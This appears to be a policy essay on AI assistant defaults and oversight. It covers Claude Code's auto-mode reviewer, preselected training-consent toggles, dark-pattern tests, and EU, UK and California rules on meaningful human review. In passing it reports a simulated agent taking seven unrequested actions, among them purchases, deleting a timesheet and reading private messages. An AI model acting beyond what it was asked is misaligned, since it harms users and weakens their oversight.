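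Even with permission prompts, users didn't have full control, because Anthropic decided which actions triggered one. But each prompt let them apply their own standard to that action. Now they have to anticipate where they would disagree with the automated reviewer and write a rule. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Jeroen Vonk (2026), a developer who had moved all his work to auto mode in June, distinguishes his own choice from the new default. He writes that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it", whereas he knew what he had switched on.

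Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Under the old default, a prompt would have appeared for most such changes even if the user had forgotten this advice. Review is opt-in under the new default, so the user has to recognize that the work is high-stakes before it starts, and then either change the mode or have a rule ready. Auto mode does block many production changes by default, but the advice is meant for cases where that may not be enough.

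### The vendor as judge

With auto mode, Anthropic supplies the agent, the reviewer, the rules and most of the evidence that the reviewer works. It also benefits when people run Claude for longer. A user who clicks "approve" may be a poor reviewer, but has no reason to care about Anthropic's sales and suffers much of the harm if a file is lost.

Despite this conflict of interest, the reviewer isn't necessarily lenient. Anthropic would suffer if Claude Code regularly destroyed customers' data, and it hired Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs to test auto mode. Errors that do little harm to Anthropic are a harder problem. Anthropic may never hear about an unwanted change that annoys one user, while an unnecessary block immediately makes the product feel worse. A company that adjusts its reviewer in response to complaints could gradually make it more permissive without anyone deciding to accept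 more harm.

Separating the roles further would help only if the parts were independent. Kiro's reviewer runs on an Anthropic model, but Amazon still chooses when to call it and what to do with the answer. OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows and lets users replace it. Claude Code can print its full rule lists, and users can add to them. Outsiders can read these rules to see what a reviewer should block, but they would also need a sample of the actions it allowed to find out how often it fails.

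## When is a default a dark pattern?

Companies usually gain something from the defaults they set, as Anthropic does when Claude works for longer without stopping. That alone doesn't make a default a dark pattern, because most useful features also benefit the company. Regulators and researchers use several tests to decide whether a default is a dark pattern, and these can give different results for the same default.

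### Four tests

The broadest test for a dark pattern comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online services. It bars online platforms from using an interface that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability "to make free and informed decisions" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

Another test compares the effort each option takes. The law's explanatory note, in Prighter's *Recital 67*, covers designs that make some choices harder or slower than others, and default settings that are very difficult to change. Outsiders can apply this test without the company's help by counting the clicks each option takes.

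Researchers also ask whether users would object if they knew what the design was doing. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) cites a definition of "sneaking" by Mathur and others that includes delaying information that users "would likely object to". The fourth test is who benefits from the design. Recital 67 mentions designs that direct people to actions that benefit the provider but may not be in their own interests.

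The main disagreement is over whether a dark pattern must be intentional. In *Dark Patterns*, de Posson (2023) argues that the term has become a catch-all that takes in ordinary marketing, and would limit it to designs that intentionally distort the average user's behavior for manipulative purposes. Recital 67 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect". The recital's broader wording is more practical, because outsiders can measure how a design affects people's choices but seldom learn why a company chose it.

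Judging a default by its effect is also difficult, because every interface influences choices. CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024) points out that any system offering choices has to frame them, and that the framing often helps users. To call an effect a distortion, we need some idea of what people would have chosen under a more neutral design.

### Which services Article 25 reaches

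Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to providers of online platforms, which are services, such as social networks, that store users' content and make it available to the public. It probably doesn't cover a programming assistant on a developer's laptop or an assistant that sorts a private inbox.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that it is a hybrid of the two, partly because users can build custom versions of it. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks and pay for independent audits, among other duties. But the designation doesn't settle whether Article 25 applies to ChatGPT, because that article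 is in the part of the law about platforms.

The article also excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. Consent to use someone's personal data for training is a data protection matter, so the most common complaint about AI defaults would largely fall outside Article 25 even if every assistant were a platform. (The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would cover more services.)

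### Evidence from cookie banners

Experiments on cookie consent come closest to measuring the distortion directly. Utz and colleagues worked with a German shopping website and randomly varied its cookie notice. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with every box already ticked, while others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. The researchers then compared their results with logs of 2,000 websites that came from Cookiebot, a supplier of such notices.

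| Accepted every category, among people who submitted a choice | Boxes empty | Boxes preselected |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

In research on defaults generally, making an option the default multiplied the odds of ending up with it by about 3.4 on average. Here the odds ratio is in the thousands, although the exact value means little because only two visitors to the German site ticked every empty box. The percentages also leave out visitors who ignored the notice. When those visitors are included, preselection led about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users to accept everything.

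Neither column shows what visitors wanted. People who left the boxes empty may have wanted to dismiss the notice just as much as people who left them ticked. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them. When the notice had only two equally prominent buttons, more visitors accepted cookies than declined them. True support for cookies was therefore probably somewhere between the extremes, and the preselected boxes caused many indifferent visitors to be recorded as consenting.

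Making the option to refuse harder to find also raises consent. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of their interactions never went beyond the first. The sample was small and mostly students, though each participant answered 32 notices during normal browsing.

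Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular UK websites for three minimum conditions that they drew from European law: users had to consent explicitly, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be preticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

### The Amazon Prime settlement

Companies can face large settlements over dark patterns that cost customers money. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that confusing screens had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent, and that Amazon knowingly made it hard to cancel. The settlement consists of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers.

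The settlement also requires interface changes that amount to a legal version of the effort test. Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Cancelling must not be difficult or time-consuming, and customers must be able to do it by the same method they used to sign up.

Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers* (2025), and its spokesperson told Fortune that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025). But the FTC obtained documents in which Amazon staff discussed the problem, with comments such as "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". Complaints about AI assistants lack such evidence of what people inside the company thought, so critics have mostly had to infer motives from screenshots and menus.

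### Preselected consent to training on chats

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large American AI developers and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default.

Anthropic joined this practice in August 2025. Until then, it had used chats for training only if users switched the setting on, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Under the new terms, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to decide whether to allow training, and those who allowed it also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice users can change at any time.

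Existing Claude users saw the choice about training in a pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button, and a small training toggle that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the toggle agreed to both the new terms and the training. Ignoring the pop-up didn't count as agreement, but after October 8 users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The toggle was pre-filled, much like a preticked cookie box.

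The pop-up does poorly on most of the tests. Refusing took an extra click, and the experiment by Utz and colleagues suggests that many people will submit whatever is preselected. Anthropic gained training data, while users might eventually get a better model whether or not they agreed. In Anthropic's favor, the pop-up disclosed the training and let users refuse on the first screen, unlike cookie notices that hid the refusal on another page. The preselected toggle's likely effect makes it fair to call it a dark pattern. The Decoder argues that the design breaks European data protection law, but it cites no regulator's decision about this pop-up.

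None of this shows that Anthropic meant to trick anyone, and the company doesn't appear to have published how many users left the toggle on. The missing figure also affects other research. Anthropic's 2026 comparison of harm in Claude Code sessions with and without auto mode used only accounts that had "opted in" to data use. If the setting was preselected for many of those users, some probably never made a deliberate choice.

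Other companies' defaults can take effort to change. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that users had to go through several layers of settings menus to stop xAI from training Grok on their data. Google's users had to leave Gemini for a separate activity page and find the right control among those for dozens of other services. The paper calls such systems "deliberately complex". The complexity is documented, but "deliberately" is an inference. A large company's menu can become confusing without anyone planning it, as controls are added over the years, though the company has little reason to fix a menu that keeps data coming in.

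*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) collects complaints that ChatGPT's setting that allows training on users' chats was on by default, and that OpenAI had renamed it, which left the available guides out of date. Some users also reported faults after they opted out and felt that these were meant to push them to opt back in. The reports are good evidence that the controls confused people, but a user could not tell a software bug from a deliberate penalty.

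### "Don't ask again" and invitations to switch

The "don't ask again" button in a permission prompt is harder to judge. Recital 67 treats repeated requests for a choice someone has already made as a possible dark pattern, and this button is the obvious way to stop them. It works as labeled, and the person who clicks it usually wants fewer interruptions.

One click in Claude Code can create a lasting rule that allows every Python script to run. A user who thought they were approving one kind of test might object if they knew. Undoing the rule takes more effort than creating it. The button would pass the tests more easily if it stated what it allowed and the next screen let the user undo the rule just as quickly. The design looks more like a careless default than a deception, because it also weakens protections that Anthropic wants to keep. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules.

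Invitations to switch to a more autonomous mode would be nagging if they continued after the user refused. Anthropic documents a single prompt for people who had chosen a different default before auto mode became standard in August 2026. One prompt after a major product change seems reasonable, and de Posson defends periodic reminders to review settings.

A second invitation is more open to criticism. Someone who chose Manual mode may see the option to approve an action and switch to auto mode dozens of times a day. The option adds no interruption, since the prompt would have appeared anyway, and one keystroke reverses the switch. But like the offer of an allow rule, it appears when people are tired of prompts, and it puts a lasting change of mode beside a decision about one command. Anthropic could reasonably say that this is when the option is most useful. Data on how many people switch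 this way, and how many switch back within a day, would help show whether they meant to change modes.

### Assistants switched on without request

Some products add an assistant that users did not ask for. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 existing products over four months. The exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments on workouts and gave users no way to turn the comments off. In the workspace app Notion, new databases came with an AI summary field that users could only "ignore", although they could delete other fields. Pressing the space bar in Notion also opened the assistant, so users could open it by accident.

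Strava's comments fail the effort test because users had no way to remove them. Most of the other examples are about prominence. A colorful button may be irritating, but people can ignore it, and Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are not deceptive in the usual sense because people know they are using AI. They also say they are not arguing that the designs are deliberately harmful. Part of their objection is environmental, since unwanted AI features use energy. That may be a good reason to oppose a default, but it doesn't show that the default tricks the user.

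A default is more serious when it gives an assistant access to private data without asking the user. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* reports that a July 2025 update automatically gave Google's Gemini access to data from Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, even for users who had turned off the setting that saves their Gemini activity. Those users had already shown some reluctance to share data and would quite likely have objected if asked.

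### What researchers have measured in AI products

The survey by Beignon and colleagues comes closest to a study of dark patterns in the interfaces of AI products, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers gathered examples from their own software, acquaintances and social media, and deliberately reported no percentages.

For *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies in October 2026. They found 788 instances of settings and actions that let people limit what a product does. The documentation stated the default for only 40% of these, and for 19% of the opt-outs that require a request to the company. Only six of the 30 products had a documented way to opt out of having people at the company review chats or records of the agent's actions.

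Users can hardly make an informed choice to keep a default if they can't find out what it does. An undocumented default isn't necessarily bad, though, and the audit covered companies' written descriptions rather than the screens people see.

Kochar and colleagues also mark Claude Code down because a model rather than the user approves actions when a session starts in auto mode. Their own standard is that users should decide in advance what an agent may do alone. A product can fall short of that standard without misleading anyone, and Anthropic announced its change publicly and notified users in the product.

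No study appears to have counted dark patterns in permission prompts or in the menus where people choose how much an agent may do alone. *DarkBench* (2025) tests whether chatbots write manipulative text, which they can do even if their settings menus are fair. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that deception is moving from visible tricks into default settings and automated suggestions, but this is a position paper and includes no measurements.

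### Prompts can fail the same tests

More friction does not always make an interface more honest. In its complaint about Prime, the FTC objected to friction in the cancellation process, and cookie notices constantly interrupt people without informing them much. Nouwens and colleagues found that a notice that blocked the page got more people to answer than a banner they could ignore, but the rate of consent was the same.

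A permission prompt can also do badly on the tests. If it shows only "python3 setup.py", most users can't make an informed decision. Approving and rejecting take one click each, but rejecting leaves the job unfinished, so the options aren't equally easy in practice. The company also gains a record that the user approved the action.

That record can shift blame onto the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its maker. A developer who approves 200 prompts a day fits the description well. If the 140th command deletes a database, the log will show that the developer approved it.

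Anthropic makes a related argument for auto mode, saying that prompts place the burden of review on users. Some of the industry's critics also object to this burden. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that off switches and consent banners leave people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. She wants protective defaults, whereas Anthropic's solution is an automated reviewer that it runs itself.

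Even when auto mode replaces the approval prompt, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so a developer who leaves auto mode on can be blamed for not switching it off. That would be harder to justify than blaming someone who clicked "approve", because a person who never opened the settings may not have known there was a decision to make.

Most users may also want fewer prompts. Many Claude Code users had bypassed prompts or written broad rules before the default changed, which makes it hard to argue that auto mode was forced on them. But their behavior isn't good evidence of what users who kept the prompts wanted, or of what newcomers would choose.

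Anthropic could test whether its default matches what users want with the method that Utz and colleagues used on cookie notices. It could randomly show new users one of three setup screens, with auto mode preselected, Manual mode preselected, or neither. Suppose 85% end up in auto mode when it is preselected. If 80% also choose it when nothing is preselected, the default mostly gives people what they want. If only 40% do, the default determines the mode for nearly half of users, and Anthropic would need to justify it with more than the fact that they didn't object.

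## What does existing law require of human oversight and of defaults?

None of the main laws on human oversight requires a company to test its defaults in that way. Most of them cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and don't address an assistant's settings. How they apply depends largely on whether a human took a real part in the decision.

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications for one job. An assistant ranks them and preselects "reject" for the bottom 150, and one button confirms the whole list. The recruiter can open any application and change the selection before confirming, but the interface doesn't require it. Reading the 150 applications at two minutes each would take five hours, while clicking the button takes a second.

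### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

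- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

These are all things the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 doesn't set a detection rate or require the recruiter to open any applications. The recruiter's screen could satisfy most of the list, because the recruiter can override any rejection before clicking. The better argument against the screen is that nobody "effectively" oversees 150 rejections with one click, and that the Act's design duty expressly covers interface tools. It is still unknown how regulators will interpret "effectively".

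The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. An organization may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The Act does not guarantee job applicants that a check will take place.

Article 14's duty on automation bias requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias. A provider could plausibly comply by putting a warning above the list of rejections, though warnings failed to protect people from biased writing assistants. There is somewhat better evidence for asking for the recruiter's own view before showing the ranking, a design that Article 14 permits but doesn't require.

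### Who is responsible for the default

The Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The provider can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

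Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. In the recruiter example, the provider preselects "reject" on the screen but tells recruiters in the manual to review every application. The employer trains its recruiters to do so but gives them one afternoon for 200 applications. Each company can blame the other for rejections nobody reviewed. The employer would probably be in more trouble because it ignored the instructions, but the provider would have to explain why its interface made that so easy.

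Documents may not reveal the problem. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the recruiter has had training and can change a rejection. To measure the detection rate, an experiment could place ten strong applicants among the bottom 150 and count how many the recruiter saves from rejection.

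### Why most assistants fall outside Article 14

For most stand-alone systems, the Act's high-risk classification depends on what the system is for. The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A coding agent is therefore not high-risk just because it could delete a company's customer database. Article 14 doesn't apply to Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default for ordinary programming.

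An assistant that falls outside the rules can come under them when its use changes. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Whether the rules apply depends on the system's intended purpose and how the organization actually uses it, even if the organization calls it "just a chatbot."

Under the Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general assistant to rank applicants could therefore have to meet the design requirements itself. It can't redesign the model, but it can usually decide whether "reject" is filled in by default.

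Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed it to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

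### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

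Rejecting a job applicant counts as a significant decision under the GDPR, whose explanatory notes give online recruiting without human intervention as an example. It is harder to say whether a recruiter's click is enough to make the decision human.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a closely related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, but it gave only a broad outline and argued that its customers made the actual lending decisions.

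The Court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe them one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

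The Court did not set a test for how much human review is enough, though people sometimes treat the ruling as one. It didn't examine how long bank staff spent on an application or what they read. Instead, it treated the score itself as the decision, and the score was automated by any standard. That result depends on the factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

Like an approval rate, the finding can't show how carefully loan officers reviewed each case, but the Court was instead judging how much the score mattered to the applicant.

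If an outside company ranks the applicants and the recruiter confirms nearly every suggested rejection, the ranking could count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. That would be much harder to argue if the recruiter regularly overturned 40 of the 150 suggested rejections. When the employer runs the assistant itself, the gap in legal protection that concerned the Court is smaller, and the dispute would be about the recruiter's part in the decision.

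In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority proposed that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). By that standard, approving a list with one click, without reading it, wouldn't count as human oversight.

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about it. The systems deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a report on Euronext. The authority found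 no human assessment, so the case doesn't settle how little human involvement is enough.

For a general-purpose assistant, Article 22 matters only when the output decides something important about a person. Archiving newsletters doesn't qualify, but sending rejection letters to applicants could. A company that switched such a task from "ask first" to "act at once" might remove the only human step and bring the decision under Article 22. (The European Commission has proposed loosening the article, but that isn't law.)

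### A default that the GDPR does regulate

Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires companies to process by default only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data a company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. It is unrelated to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which covers manipulative interfaces.

This applies to general-purpose assistants today. A company would struggle to defend an assistant that copied a whole inbox by default to answer a question about one message. A preselected toggle that allows training on chats is more debatable. The company could argue that the chats are necessary for the purpose of training. A critic could answer that users came for help with a task, so training should stay off until they turn it on.

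One part of Article 25(2) comes close to requiring a permission prompt. It bars companies from making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people by default, without the individual's intervention. In Yan's simulated day of errands, the assistant asked to post publicly that the user was traveling. A product that published such posts without asking could break this rule if its maker was legally responsible for the data. But a single click would probably count as intervention, even from a user who hadn't read the prompt.

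Otherwise, the rule has little to do with whether users check what the assistant does. It doesn't stop an assistant from running commands or deleting project files without approval. In the hiring example, it could prevent the assistant from searching every applicant's social media by default or keeping rejected applications for years, but not from preselecting "reject".

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

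The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version. The new provisions took full effect on February 5, 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can also specify by regulation which cases do or don't meet the test.

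The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explained the test in March in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have authority to change it. The reviewer also needs suitable training and should take the relevant data into account. This review has to happen for every decision before the organization applies it, so occasional spot checks aren't enough.

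A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* nearly matches the recruiter example. A hiring tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The recruiter who clicks one button for 150 unread applications does even less review.

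Employers often seem to make solely automated decisions without realising it. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers described their hiring processes to the ICO for its report *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. The employers had volunteered and the ICO didn't audit them, so the report can't show how widespread this is across the economy.

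The ICO also noticed that, in the same process, a manager weighs up the successful candidates' answers while low scorers may get no human judgment. The preselected list has the same effect, because the recruiter has most reason to read the 50 applications that could lead to a hire.

The UK employer could still keep the one-button list. In its March coverage of the draft, Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's view that the new law moves from "a prohibition with exceptions" to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other data, the employer must tell applicants about the automated decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

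Human review then becomes opt-in, and the rejected applicant has to ask for it. Research on defaults gives good reason to expect that few will, and many people don't know they can. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to human intervention under EU law.

The guidance isn't final. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice, but on November 13 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

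### California's definition of human involvement

California has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology under its consumer privacy law, as recorded in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*. Businesses don't have to comply with these rules until January 1, 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

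The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decisions. The second phrase means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze it, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
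- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter may meet the first and third conditions but fails the second by confirming the list without reading it. Reading only the scores probably wouldn't be enough either, since the applications are obviously relevant. This requirement is sensible because reviewers of AI-drafted messages and code also needed information from outside the draft to find mistakes.

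An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. Under that wording, the hiring assistant could have been covered even if the recruiter read every application. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that the narrower definition appears to reach only decisions that fully replace human judgment. The definition seems broader than that as written, because a person who merely clicks doesn't meet the three conditions. In practice, though, the employer will usually be the first to judge whether its recruiters meet them.

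A business has a reason to judge its own human involvement generously, because enough involvement exempts it from the duties on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). According to the National Law Review, those duties include giving people access to information about the decision and, in some contexts, a right to opt out. Where people can opt out, automated decisions remain the default, and most applicants will probably stay with it, as in the UK.

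Neither test is very relevant to an ordinary assistant's permission settings. A developer who lets Claude delete old files isn't making a significant decision about another person, so the quality of the developer's review doesn't matter under these rules.

### How much would the recruiter have to do?

The answer depends on the recruiter's behavior, so it can differ for the same screen. The EU column below is the least certain because there is no settled test. The UK column follows the ICO's draft guidance.

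| What the recruiter does with the 150 | EU, GDPR Article 22 | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the list unread | Probably solely automated | Solely automated | No human involvement |
| Reads 15 at random and confirms the rest | Unclear for the other 135 | The other 135 are solely automated | Probably no human involvement for the other 135 |
| Looks at every score but opens no applications | Unclear | Probably solely automated | Probably no human involvement |
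| Reads every application and can change any result | Probably a human decision, unless the ranking is decisive in practice | Meaningful human involvement | Human involvement |

Reading a random 15 of the rejected applications is a good way to find out whether the ranking makes mistakes. If a tenth of the rejections are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them about four times in five (1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79). But the check doesn't help a qualified applicant among the other 135 unless the recruiter then reads more. The ICO's objection to spot checks therefore makes sense for decisions about individuals, although spot checks work well for monitoring a system as a whole.

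The table would be the same if the assistant left every box empty and the recruiter ticked "reject" 150 times without reading. Preselection matters because it makes what the first row describes so easy. The employer's own logs may record the recruiter confirming 150 rejections within a few seconds of opening the list. An employer could keep the preselected boxes and have its recruiters read everything, but that would take five hours and remove much of the reason for buying the tool.

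## What standards for defaults have been proposed, and do they fit the evidence?

Current laws rarely settle whether an assistant must ask an ordinary user before it acts. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would settle this for one kind of action, entering into a contract. The European Union's legislators are now considering the proposal.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

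The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) converts the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation, which applies directly and replaces 27 national versions. It also adds rules on dark patterns, addictive design, subscriptions and other digital practices, including AI agents that buy things for consumers.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behavior. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the new ban would apply to every business with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban could therefore cover the settings menu of an assistant sold to consumers.

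The proposal would also ban 62 practices in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts could matter for Claude Code, which shows an option to switch to auto mode in Manual mode's prompts.

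The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. A separate article bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

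### How the proposal treats defaults

The proposal has no single policy on defaults. What happens to a consumer who does nothing depends on the feature:

| Feature | If the consumer does nothing |
|---|---|
| Paid virtual currency in a game, for minors | It stays off until a parent approves it |
| A free trial that is ending | No paid contract begins |
| Autoplay and similar addictive features | They can stay on until the consumer turns them off |
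| How often an AI agent asks before buying | There is no default, because the consumer has to choose |

A preselected option that fits none of these rows could still violate Article 10's general ban. Experiments with cookie notices have shown that preselection changes choices, but showing that a setting distorts *economic* behavior is harder, even though the proposal defines the idea broadly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision.

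The proposal may not apply to Anthropic's preselected toggle for training on chats, which would otherwise be an obvious test case. Existing EU laws take precedence where they overlap with the proposal, and the GDPR already covers consent to the use of personal data.

### A required choice for agents that buy things

Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them without human intervention. The first time consumers use such an agent, they must expressly choose how much to confirm, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry. They can:

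- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, using criteria they set themselves, such as a maximum price;
- confirm nothing.

Consumers can change the setting at any time. When the agent does ask, it must first show basic information, such as the price and the seller. Dolejš adds that the business must give consumers a lasting record of their choice, and that simple shopping tools built on fixed rules could be covered too.

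The definition might cover the inbox assistant if the assistant can accept a plumber's quote by email. But archiving or deleting a message doesn't create a contract, so Article 26 wouldn't require a choice about those actions. The article also excludes financial services. Of the seven unrequested actions in Yan's simulated day of errands, only buying the $25 lounge pass clearly falls under the article. The $12 travel insurance is probably a financial service, and the other five actions, such as deleting a timesheet and reading private messages, involve no purchase.

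A stricter rule applies when the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest. The agent must then disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose to confirm nothing. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask first.

The disclosure itself seems unlikely to help much, since warnings didn't reduce the influence of biased writing assistants in experiments. But the rule could still work by making commissions less attractive. A company that wants its agent to buy groceries without interrupting the user would have to give up commissions from the shops. If most companies take the commissions anyway, consumers will see a disclosure with nearly every purchase and will probably stop reading it.

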